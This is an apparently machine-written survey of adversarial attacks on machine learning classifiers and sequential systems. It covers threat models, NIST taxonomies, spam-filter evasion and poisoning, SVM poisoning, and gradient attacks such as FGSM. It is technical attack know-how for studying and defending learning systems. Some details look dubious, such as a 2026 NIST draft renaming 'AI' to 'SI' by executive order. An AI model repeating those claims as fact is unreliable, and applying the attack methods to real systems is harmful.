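# Adversarial attacks on machine learning classifiers and on sequential prediction and control systems

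## What an attacker can do to a learning system

An adversarial attack on a machine learning system is a deliberate change to its inputs, training data or rewards that makes it err in a way the attacker wants. Research in the early 2000s focused on spam filters. The field grew quickly after 2013, when researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could mislead a neural network, and it has since spread to systems that predict or act over time, such as forecasting models, trained robots and industrial controllers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 papers on the subject between 2021 and July 2024.

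### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The input is a list of numbers, x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. The output is a label, usually with a probability for each possible label. The classifier computes the output from the input using a formula with adjustable numbers, the parameters w. A large neural network has billions of parameters. If the output is a continuous quantity such as a price, the task is regression.

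Training is the search for good parameters. In supervised learning, the developer collects examples with known answers and picks a loss function, which gives each prediction a number that is larger for worse predictions. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right label. If a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is 0.11; if it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Training therefore moves the parameters w in many small steps the opposite way, w ← w − η∇L(w), where L is the average loss on the training examples and η is the step size. The developer then usually freezes the parameters and deploys the model.

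An attacker can apply the same calculation to the input. With w held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to x shows which small changes to the picture would raise the loss fastest.

### Systems that predict or act over time

A frozen classifier processes each input independently. Other systems run over time steps t = 1, 2, 3, ..., and what happens at one step affects the next.

An online learner never stops training. At each step it receives an input xₜ, makes a prediction, receives the correct answer yₜ and immediately adjusts its parameters, typically by a single gradient step. A fraud detector that updates on each day's confirmed cases works this way.

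A time-series forecaster predicts future values from past ones. The simplest kind might predict tomorrow's electricity demand as a weighted sum of demand on the last few days. Neural forecasters replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function.

In the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, a learner picks one of several options, or arms, at each step and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. It never finds out what reward the other arms would have given. A website that chooses which advertisement to show, with clicks as rewards, faces this problem. The learner's performance is usually measured by its regret, which is the average reward of the best arm times the number of steps, minus the sum of the average rewards of the arms the learner picked. If the best arm has an average reward of 0.6 and another has 0.5, picking the worse arm a hundred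 times adds 10 to the regret. A good learner's regret grows much more slowly than the number of steps.

A Markov decision process adds a state, such as the position of a robot. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the present state and action. A policy maps what the agent observes to an action. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high total reward, usually the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is below 1 so that later rewards count for less.

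Control engineers have long worked with a special case in which the best policy has an exact formula. The state xₜ of a linear system lists the machine's deviations from where the engineer wants it to be. It evolves as xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ plus noise, where uₜ is the command and A and B are fixed matrices. Each step adds a penalty of xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ, which grows with the size of the deviations and commands, and the matrices Q and R set their relative weights. The controller that minimises this penalty over a long run is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It uses the rule uₜ = −Kxₜ, where K is a fixed gain matrix that the engineer computes from A, B, Q and R.

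### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. A claim of security means little without a threat model, since any classifier fails against an attacker who can replace the input with a different one. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) extends a taxonomy that Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006, and uses the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability to define an optimisation problem whose solution is the attack. For an attack on a trained classifier f, the problem is to find the change δ to the input x that maximises the loss of f(x + δ) against the true label y, while keeping the size of δ within ε. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the threat model allows.

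Attacks on learning systems can be grouped by the attacker's goal. An integrity attack makes the system produce the wrong outputs the attacker wants while it otherwise works as usual. For example, one piece of malware gets past a detector. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users. Vassilev and colleagues classify energy-latency attacks, which feed a model inputs that increase its computing time and power use, as availability attacks. Privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model, are a separate subject.

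Attacks also differ in breadth. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted if the attacker cares about particular samples or users, and indiscriminate if any will do. They treat whether the attacker needs one specific wrong label or will accept any wrong label as a separate question. Other writers use "targeted" in both senses. Vassilev and colleagues use it for a chosen wrong label in attacks on trained models, and for a few chosen samples in attacks on training data, so its meaning depends on the context. In sequential systems, a targeted attack might make a bandit learner pull one chosen arm or push a forecast to a chosen value, while an indiscriminate attack just raises the regret or the control cost.

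A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and parameters. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it tests a system against the worst adversary. Biggio and Roli regard the damage done by a white-box attack as an upper bound on what the system may suffer. This is right only if the evaluator has found something close to the best attack, which can be hard, especially when the system has a defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces, and Vassilev and colleagues include such attacks in the white-box category.

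A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or must work from another model. Grey-box cases fall between this and full knowledge of the system. Typically, a grey-box attacker knows what kind of model is in use and which features it reads, but has neither the training data nor the parameters. Such an attacker can collect similar data, train a substitute model and craft the attack on that, in the hope that it will also work on the real target. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker needs some idea of which features matter. For example, if a malware detector monitors what a program does when it runs, an attacker who adds code that never executes will change nothing that the detector measures, and will learn nothing from its outputs. For a sequential system, the attacker's knowledge can also include the learner's update rule, its current internal state, and the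 dynamics of the world it acts in.

The main families of attack differ in what the attacker can change. An evasion attack changes only the inputs to a trained model. Such an input, called an adversarial example, is changed deliberately, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. A poisoning attack changes the data or rewards from which a model learns. A backdoor is behaviour planted during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. To plant a backdoor through data and then use it, the attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs.

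Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities: control of training data, of the model's parameters, of test inputs and of source code; query access; and a "label limit", which is a restriction because the attacker can insert training examples but cannot choose their labels. The application also limits what an attacker can change. For example, malware must still do its damage after the attacker has disguised it.

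Classifiers and sequential systems expose different surfaces:

| Where the attacker acts | Classifier | Sequential system |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs in use | A single picture, file or message | The recent values that a forecaster reads; the observation that a policy receives at each step |
| Training data | Examples in the training set | Stored histories; the live stream from which an online learner updates |
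| Labels | The answers attached to training examples | The outcomes that an online learner receives after each prediction |
| Rewards | Nothing to attack, since a classifier receives none | The payoff after each pull of a bandit's arm; the reward at each step of a Markov decision process |
| Sensors | The camera or microphone, or the object in front of it | The measurements that a feedback controller turns into commands |
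| Model and code | Parameters and software libraries | The same, including a controller's gain K |
| Queries | Test inputs and the labels or scores that come back | Probes of a trained policy and a record of its actions |

Evasion and poisoning are clearly distinct for a frozen classifier but overlap for an online learner, which updates on the data it receives. A falsified data point can cause an immediate wrong prediction and also make the updated model worse.

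### Measuring the size of a change

Enforcing a budget requires a measure of size, and most of the literature uses one of two norms. The l-infinity norm of a change δ is the largest absolute change to any single number in the input. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A statement that a model resists changes "up to 0.03" is meaningless without the norm and the scale of the inputs. In a picture of four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, the change (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0) has an l-infinity norm of 0.04 and an l2 norm of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The change (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) has an l-infinity norm of 0.03 and an l2 norm of 0.06. An l-infinity budget of 0.035 therefore allows only the second change, while an l2 budget of 0.055 allows only the first. The two norms differ much more in a real picture. A colour image of 224 by 224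 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and changing every one by 0.01 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.01 but an l2 norm of about 3.9.

The main measures of defence all refer to such a budget. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. If a classifier gets 95 of 100 pictures right and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those, its robust accuracy is 55%, and a better attack may later lower that figure. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change a given output, so better attacks within that budget cannot invalidate it. Adversarial training, the most common way of raising robust accuracy, trains a model on attacked inputs generated against it as it learns.

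An attacker on a sequential system makes a change δₜ at every step, so a limit on each change alone does not determine how much the attacker can change in total. Researchers often use the sum of the sizes of all the changes instead, which they call the attack cost.

### What time adds

The effects of an attack on a control system accumulate over time. One example is an LQR problem with a scalar state, A = 1.2, B = 1, Q = 0.56 and R = 1. Without control, the state's deviation from its target of zero grows by 20% per step. With the optimal gain, K = 0.7, the deviation halves at every step instead. If an attacker adds 1 to every sensor reading, the controller commands −0.7(xₜ + 1), and the state moves from zero to −0.7, −1.05 and −1.225, eventually settling at −1.4. This deviation is larger than the error of 1 in each reading because each wrong command acts on a state that earlier wrong commands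 had already displaced.

The victim's actions also change its later inputs. The clearest example is a bandit learner, which receives rewards only from the arms it pulls. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6 and arm B always gives 0.5. A naive learner tries each arm once, starting with A, and from then on pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. If an attacker lowers the first reward from A by 0.2, to 0.4, the learner switches to B, keeps receiving 0.5, and never pulls A again. After 1,000 steps its regret is 99.9. The attacker doesn't need to falsify anything after the first step, because the learner has stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake. Competent bandit algorithms return to neglected arms from time to time, which forces the attacker to tamper with the rewards again, and the amount of tampering this requires can be calculated precisely.

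Despite these advantages, someone attacking a running system must choose δₜ before seeing what comes next, whereas someone altering a picture can see the whole picture before choosing δ. Any perturbation the attacker uses up in a quiet hour is also unavailable in a critical one. (Poisoning a stored log is the exception, because the attacker can see the whole sequence.) The attacker of a running system therefore faces a planning problem much like the victim's, and since 2016 researchers have formulated such attacks as control problems in which the victim is the system to be steered.

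### The NIST taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

NIST's 2025 taxonomy divides the field into predictive AI, which covers classifiers and regression, and generative AI, which covers systems such as chatbots. Within each category, it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and gives every kind of attack an identifier; evasion, for example, is NISTAML.022. For generative AI, it adds a goal called misuse, in which a user gets around the developer's restrictions on the model. The taxonomy revises guidelines from January 2024. When NIST announced the final text, it highlighted the new index of attacks and the restructured section on generative AI.

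The taxonomy covers sequential systems less thoroughly. NIST describes the 2025 report as covering attacks on all viable learning methods, including reinforcement learning, which the report defines. But neither rewards nor sensors appear among the six capabilities. One can class a bandit's falsified rewards as training data and a controller's falsified readings as test inputs, but this leaves out what is particular to them, the feedback from one step to the next. Biggio and Roli acknowledge a similar limit, restricting their framework to supervised learning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) does not fill the gap either. It sorts attacks by the direction in which harm flows between data and model, so that poisoning runs from data to model and model theft from model to model, and it leaves classical adversarial examples to earlier surveys.

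NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition, Special Publication 2400-102, on 9 November, with a comment period until 18 December. The draft keeps the old title and the dimensions of goal, capability, knowledge and stage of learning. The main change is its focus on attacks against agentic systems, which now have their own index; the 2025 edition had only a short section on agents, within its generative half. The draft also replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, because an executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications, as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

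The glossary of the 2025 edition defines an agent as a program that interacts with its environment and takes self-directed actions towards a goal set from outside. An agent is a sequential system because its later inputs depend on its earlier actions, so the draft brings NIST's taxonomy closer to the problems of time described above. However, NIST's announcement does not mention forecasters, bandit learners or feedback controllers.

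## Spam filters and support vector machines, 1988 to 2012

The theory of corrupted training data is older than the spam filters on which researchers first tested attacks. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined learning from examples as finding, with high probability, a rule whose error is below a chosen target ε, whatever distribution the examples come from. A year later he let an adversary falsify some of the examples. Kearns and Li (1988), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, then worked out how much falsification any learner can withstand.

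### The limit on malicious errors

Each example the learner receives in this model is genuine with probability 1 − β and chosen freely by the adversary with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distributions and the learner's internal state. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once β reaches ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, the limit on β is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, and neither more computing time nor more examples will raise it.

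In the proof, the adversary makes the data look the same whichever of two candidate rules is true. The proof uses four messages, u, v, w and x. Both rules count v as spam and x as legitimate. Rule 1 also counts u as spam and w as legitimate, and rule 2 does the reverse. If rule 1 is true, genuine spam is 10% u and 90% v, and the adversary replaces 1/11 of the spam examples with w. If rule 2 is true, genuine spam is 10% w and 90% v, and the adversary replaces 1/11 of the spam examples with u.

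| Examples labelled spam | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, if rule 1 is true | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Genuine, if rule 2 is true | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| What the learner receives in either case | 1/11 | 9/11 | 1/11 |

The adversary does the same with the legitimate examples, so the learner has no evidence for choosing between the rules. It has to guess about u and w, and any wrong guess misclassifies 10% of the spam or 10% of the legitimate mail, which misses the target. If β is above 1/11, the adversary can behave honestly part of the time.

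Random errors do far less damage than malicious ones. Angluin and Laird had studied examples whose labels flip by chance, and found efficient algorithms that tolerate any flip rate below one half for some useful families of rules. Chance flips average out over many examples, whereas a malicious adversary can put every error where there is the least genuine evidence.

The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, and a learner may do better on an easier one. In the worst case, the limit is correct to within a constant factor. Kearns and Li showed that, for a finite set of candidate rules, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples succeeds whenever β is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take impossibly long. Learning just under the limit also takes many examples. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner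 facing β = ε/(1 + ε) − Δ needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how rich the set of rules is. With a 10% error target, narrowing the gap Δ from one percentage point to a tenth of a point raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000. Theorists still work on the model. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares it with one in which the adversary picks which examples to corrupt.

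### Good words and the spam arms race

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word occurs in past spam and in past legitimate mail. Each word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. The filter scores a message by adding the weights of its words to a constant, and it blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. This method is a linear classifier, called "naive Bayes" because it treats words as independent.

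Zdziarski (2008) recalled in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that most filter authors expected such filters to win because they adapted to new mail. Instead, spammers and filter authors kept adapting to each other. Because these filters add up the weights of the words in a message, a spammer can lower the score by adding words typical of legitimate mail, which is called the good-word attack. Suppose a message scores 3.0 against a threshold of 0, and the spammer knows some words with a weight of −0.8 each. Three of them bring the score down to 0.6, and a fourth brings it to −0.2, so the message gets through. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, the filter's estimate that the message is spam has dropped from 95% to 45%, although the text of the advertisement hasn't changed.

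Paul Graham, who did much to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that spammers could not know which innocent words to add to get past a person's filter, because the most innocent words are the names of that person's friends and the terms of their work. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the evidence, including his own 2004 demonstration against the filter POPFile. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the copies got through. He then used a web bug, a remote image that reports back when the recipient's mail program loads it, to learn which messages had been delivered, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in them. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had a small set of words that would carry spam past the filter. Graham was therefore wrong that a spammer can't discover such words, although blocking remote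 images closes this particular channel.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, turned the arms race into a formal game. Their spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers a message's score by at least the gap between the score and the threshold, and makes those changes only if they cost less than delivery is worth. If every added word costs the same, the answer is to add the most innocent words first, which is the good-word attack again. The filter replies by working backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that the spammer would have turned into x′:

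P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over all x such that A(x) = x′

where A is the spammer's best strategy. A message padded with suspiciously convenient words then looks like spam, because many ordinary spam messages would have ended up in that form.

Dalvi and colleagues compared an ordinary naive Bayes filter with an adversary-aware one on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 and the ordinary filter missed 408.

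These figures overstate how well the defence works. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, while the spammer kept attacking the old filter, so the test did not include an adaptive attack. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adjusting, with the spammer modelling each new filter as naive Bayes. The game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Once spammers had overused a word, the retrained filter stopped treating it as a sign of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped the word, and in the next round the filter treated it as a sign of legitimate mail again.

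### Finding a cheap evasion with queries

The spammer in Dalvi's model knew every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) removed that assumption. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one accepted message, and can submit any other message to see whether the filter blocks it. He also has an ideal message he would like to send, and each departure from it carries a penalty. He wants to find an accepted message whose penalty is close to the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, the size of the classifier and the size of the two starting messages.

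If the features are continuous, the attacker can recover the weights of a linear classifier almost exactly. He starts with the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the accepted one. When a change flips the verdict, he knows that feature matters and sets the size of its weight to 1. He uses binary search on that feature to find the decision boundary, then moves the feature back by one unit, which leaves a gap of 1 in the score. Next he changes each other feature in turn until the verdict flips again. If a change of 0.5 closes the gap, that feature's weight has size 2. Finally he returns to his ideal message and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, because changing any other would cost more for the same reduction in score. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get as close to the minimum cost as the attacker likes.

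Spam filters mostly record whether a word is present or absent, so an attacker can't change a feature by a small amount. Deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the classification is NP-complete, so there is unlikely to be an efficient method for learning the whole filter. Lowd and Meek's algorithm lets an attacker evade the filter without doing so. It starts from a message the filter accepts and lists its differences from the spam the attacker would ideally send. It removes any difference it can without getting the message blocked, and replaces any two differences with a single new one where that works. When neither move is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a message with fewer than half as many changes could pass, it would have to contain one change that did more to get the message accepted than the two least useful changes in the current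 message combined, and the algorithm would already have made that swap.

Lowd and Meek ran the method against two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages with almost 290,000 features. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median successful attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took 261,000 queries. An attacker who used only the 1,000 most common words needed 34 changes but 25,000 queries. Against the maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights to separate the two classes directly, the medians with the same 1,000 words were 12 changes and 10,000 queries. No attack changed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of words needed.

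The averages exclude the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a feature that changed the filter's decision. The filters were also not updated during the attacks, and an operator might well notice 10,000 test messages. According to Graham-Cumming's summary, the same two researchers found in a companion study of good words that retraining stopped every attack they tried, even when the retraining data contained attack messages.

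### Poisoning the training mail

Spam researchers often used "poisoning" for any attempt to confuse a filter with extra words, including the good-word attack. Graham-Cumming's review also describes an attack on the training data itself. His test filter retrained on every message, using its own classifications as labels. He sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, because each new spam word lowers the probabilities of the old ones. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning is real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

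Attackers of spam filters may have aims other than getting spam delivered. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) proposed a taxonomy of attacks, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) set out in full and Biggio and Roli later extended. The taxonomy separates integrity from availability attacks, targeted from indiscriminate attacks, and causative from exploratory attacks. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack only exploits the trained model's mistakes. The three distinctions are independent, which gives eight classes of attack.

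An integrity attack on a spam filter gets spam accepted, and an availability attack gets legitimate mail rejected. In one causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at which words appear can't tell the two apart, so if it learns that the first message is legitimate, it will tend to accept the second. Spam researchers had studied causative availability attacks less, but one of these did the most damage.

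In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, by sending it mail that it would correctly learn as spam. The attacker could write the body of the messages but not the headers. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's spam score without changing the scores of other words, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best to include as many words as possible. Nelson and colleagues filled each attack message with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, about 100 in 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that point, they argued, most users would gain nothing from the filter. An attacker with something to sell may also want this outcome, because a user who switches the filter off will see all the spam.

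The 1% figure counts messages, and Nelson and colleagues note that the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, which implies roughly three times as many at 1%. The attacker therefore controlled most of the training text.

A narrower version of the attack blocks one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words he expects to appear in that message. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target messages.

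Nelson and colleagues also proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains small filters with and without each new message and discards the message if including it lowers accuracy on a held-out sample too much. In a preliminary test, it rejected all the dictionary messages and no ordinary spam. It failed against the narrower attack because those messages cause the filter to misclassify only a future email that the held-out sample doesn't contain.

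Kearns and Li showed that with 1% of examples corrupted, no learner can guarantee an error below about 1%, but one that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the examples can guarantee an error only slightly above 4%, far below the 36% for SpamBayes. The comparison is loose, since that guarantee assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, but it suggests that much of the damage came from the way SpamBayes learns and that a different learner could have avoided it.

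### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

The dictionary attack works because SpamBayes scores each word independently. In most learning methods, the parameters interact, so a single new example can shift all of them. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) presented a general way to choose the most harmful example.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, subject to a penalty for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. Its output has the form

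f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b

where yᵢ is the label of training point xᵢ and the kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs. The linear kernel is the ordinary dot product, while other kernels give curved boundaries. Training chooses the weights αᵢ, between 0 and a cap C, and the offset b. Most points usually end up with a weight of 0 and could be removed without changing anything. The points exactly on the margin, which have weights between 0 and C, satisfy yᵢf(xᵢ) = 1.

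The attacker adds one point z with a label c of his choosing. He also holds a validation set of correctly labelled examples, and wants the trained SVM to do as badly as possible on it:

maximise over z: L(z) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖf(xₖ)), where f is the SVM trained on the original data plus (z, c)

The attacker's optimisation problem contains another one, the victim's training. To follow the gradient of L, the attacker has to know how the solution to the training problem changes with z.

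A simple example shows how an attacker can calculate a learner's response to a change in its training data without retraining it. Suppose the learner estimates a quantity as the average w of nine genuine readings xᵢ and one reading z from the attacker. The average minimises the sum of squared errors, so the errors add up to zero: Σ(w − xᵢ) + (w − z) = 0. This must remain true after the attacker changes z slightly. Differentiating with respect to z gives 10 ∂w/∂z − 1 = 0, so ∂w/∂z = 1/10.

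Biggio and colleagues do the same with the SVM's optimality conditions. Let a be the weight of the attack point, held constant during a small step. The points on the margin must stay on it, and the sum of all weights times labels must stay at zero. For a small move of z this requires

Σⱼ yⱼK(xⱼ, xᵢ) ∂αⱼ + a c ∂K(z, xᵢ) + ∂b = 0 for every margin point i, and Σⱼ yⱼ ∂αⱼ = 0

where j runs over the margin points. With m margin points there are m + 1 linear equations in m + 1 unknowns, the changes ∂αⱼ and ∂b, and a matrix inversion solves them. The gradient follows:

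∂L = −Σₖ yₖ [ Σⱼ yⱼK(xⱼ, xₖ) ∂αⱼ + a c ∂K(z, xₖ) + ∂b ]

where k runs over the validation points with a positive loss. The middle term in the brackets is the direct influence of the attack point. The other two are the shifts it causes in the rest of the model.

The attack starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped. It moves this attack point a small step along the gradient, updates the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the gradient formula holds only while the same points stay on the margin. If the attack point's weight drops to 0, the gradient vanishes and the attack stalls.

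Biggio and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0), using a linear SVM and 100 training images. In the runs they show, adding one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Much of the increase came from optimising the image, since flipping an image's label without altering the image did significantly less harm. The altered images came to look more like the class they were labelled as. For example, the foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 became straighter.

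The attacker again controlled about 1% of the data, one image in 101, but this time without using enormous messages. However, the attacker knew the training set and could choose the label, and each image strongly affects a classifier trained on only about 100. When Biggio and colleagues added more attack points, the average error over many random samples rose steadily with the attacker's share of the data, though results varied a great deal between runs.

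The weakness may arise partly because SVMs minimise a convex stand-in for the number of mistakes, since minimising the mistakes themselves is usually too slow. In 2011 *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* proved a limit on the malicious noise that any such method can tolerate when it learns a linear boundary with a margin γ. It also gave a different kind of efficient algorithm that tolerates noise of order εγ√log(1/γ), whereas earlier efficient algorithms tolerated noise of order εγ.

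### The state of belief in 2012

By 2012 researchers had made a good case that learning systems fail when someone has a reason to break the assumption that training data and future data come from the same source. They advised denying attackers feedback, retraining often and screening the training data. This advice suits a mail filter, whose operator controls the feedback and gets a steady supply of new mail. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about the current filter would help against later ones.

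Almost all the evidence on evasion came from linear models, so it could not show whether a model with a more complicated boundary would resist better. This was reasonable to suspect, because the weakness might have been peculiar to adding up independent weights. Biggio and colleagues did use a curved boundary, but only for poisoning and only on artificial data with two features. The spam experiments also measured the size of an evasion in words, and a person who opened the message could see the padding. None of them tested whether a change too small for a person to notice would be enough. Researchers used gradient attacks to study both questions from 2013.

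Poisoning was also hard to scale. The attack's derivation requires the SVM's training problem to be convex, with optimality conditions that the attacker can write down and differentiate, and the attack retrains the SVM after every step. Training a neural network on millions of examples is not a convex problem, and repeating it after every step would take a lot of computation. The attacks up to 2012 also aimed to cause errors on ordinary inputs, either one expected email or a whole test set, and backdoors became a major subject only from 2017.

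## Gradient attacks on neural networks, from 2013

The attacks on spam filters left open whether a model with a curved decision boundary would resist evasion better, and whether a change too small to notice could fool a classifier. Two groups answered these questions in 2013 by treating evasion as an optimisation problem and using gradients to solve it.

### Malware detectors and image networks

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is too high. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

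minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the difference between the two files. The attacker takes small steps against the gradient of g. If a step goes beyond d_max, he moves the point back to the edge of the allowed region. The attack pushes the score as low as it can, because an operator could catch a file that only just crossed the threshold by adjusting the threshold slightly.

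The detectors counted about 100 keywords that mark the objects inside a PDF. Removing an object tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear SVM. Since the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere, the attacker added the most helpful keyword until its count reached a cap, then moved on to the next. SVMs with a curved boundary also failed, but only after more additions. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), this was the first evidence that attackers can evade non-linear malware detectors, and it contradicted an earlier report.

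Neural networks were also vulnerable, but small gradients at first made them seem much more robust. Their output g passed through a sigmoid function, which maps any score into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). At an output of 0.9999 this factor is about 0.0001, so the attack had almost no gradient to follow and stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulls the file towards known legitimate files, and the attack began to work on the networks too.

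Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label l to a picture x:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel value between 0 and 1

The loss falls as the network becomes more confident in l, and the first term penalises large changes. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser, and adjusted c to find the smallest change that worked. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a range of pictures as ostriches. The root-mean-square change across 64 pictures was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image.

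This surprised researchers because the networks were accurate on new pictures. They had assumed that such a network would also correctly classify pictures nearly identical to one it got right, since an invisible change can't turn one object into another. The assumption seemed to hold for random noise. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, but a network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how a network handles the worst input nearby.

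### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, each very improbable but so densely scattered that almost every picture has one nearby. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions, and that networks are vulnerable to them because the networks are too linear.

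The argument starts with a linear model, whose score is wᵀx = Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε shifts the score by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Each term is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which contributes ε|wᵢ|. The best attack is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it shifts the score by

ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

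For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, the l1 norm of the weights is 30.72. With a budget of ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can shift the score by 30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this is enough to lower the probability of the right class from 62% to 38%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and each change has a random sign, the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, about 55 times smaller. This would explain why the networks tolerated so much random noise. The shift an attacker can cause also grows with the number of inputs, unless the average weight shrinks in proportion.

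A neural network is not linear, but designers build modern networks largely from near-linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the loss L as linear close to the input x, so that its gradient plays the role of w. The result is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where y is the true label. It needs only one gradient calculation. For a logistic regression model that separates 3s from 7s, the method is exact, and with ε = 0.25 it raised the error from 1.6% to 99%. On all ten digits with the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is visible, although people can still read the digits. On GoogLeNet, a much larger image network, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a classification with ε = 0.007. Researchers soon used the same gradients to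 attack physical objects and game-playing agents.

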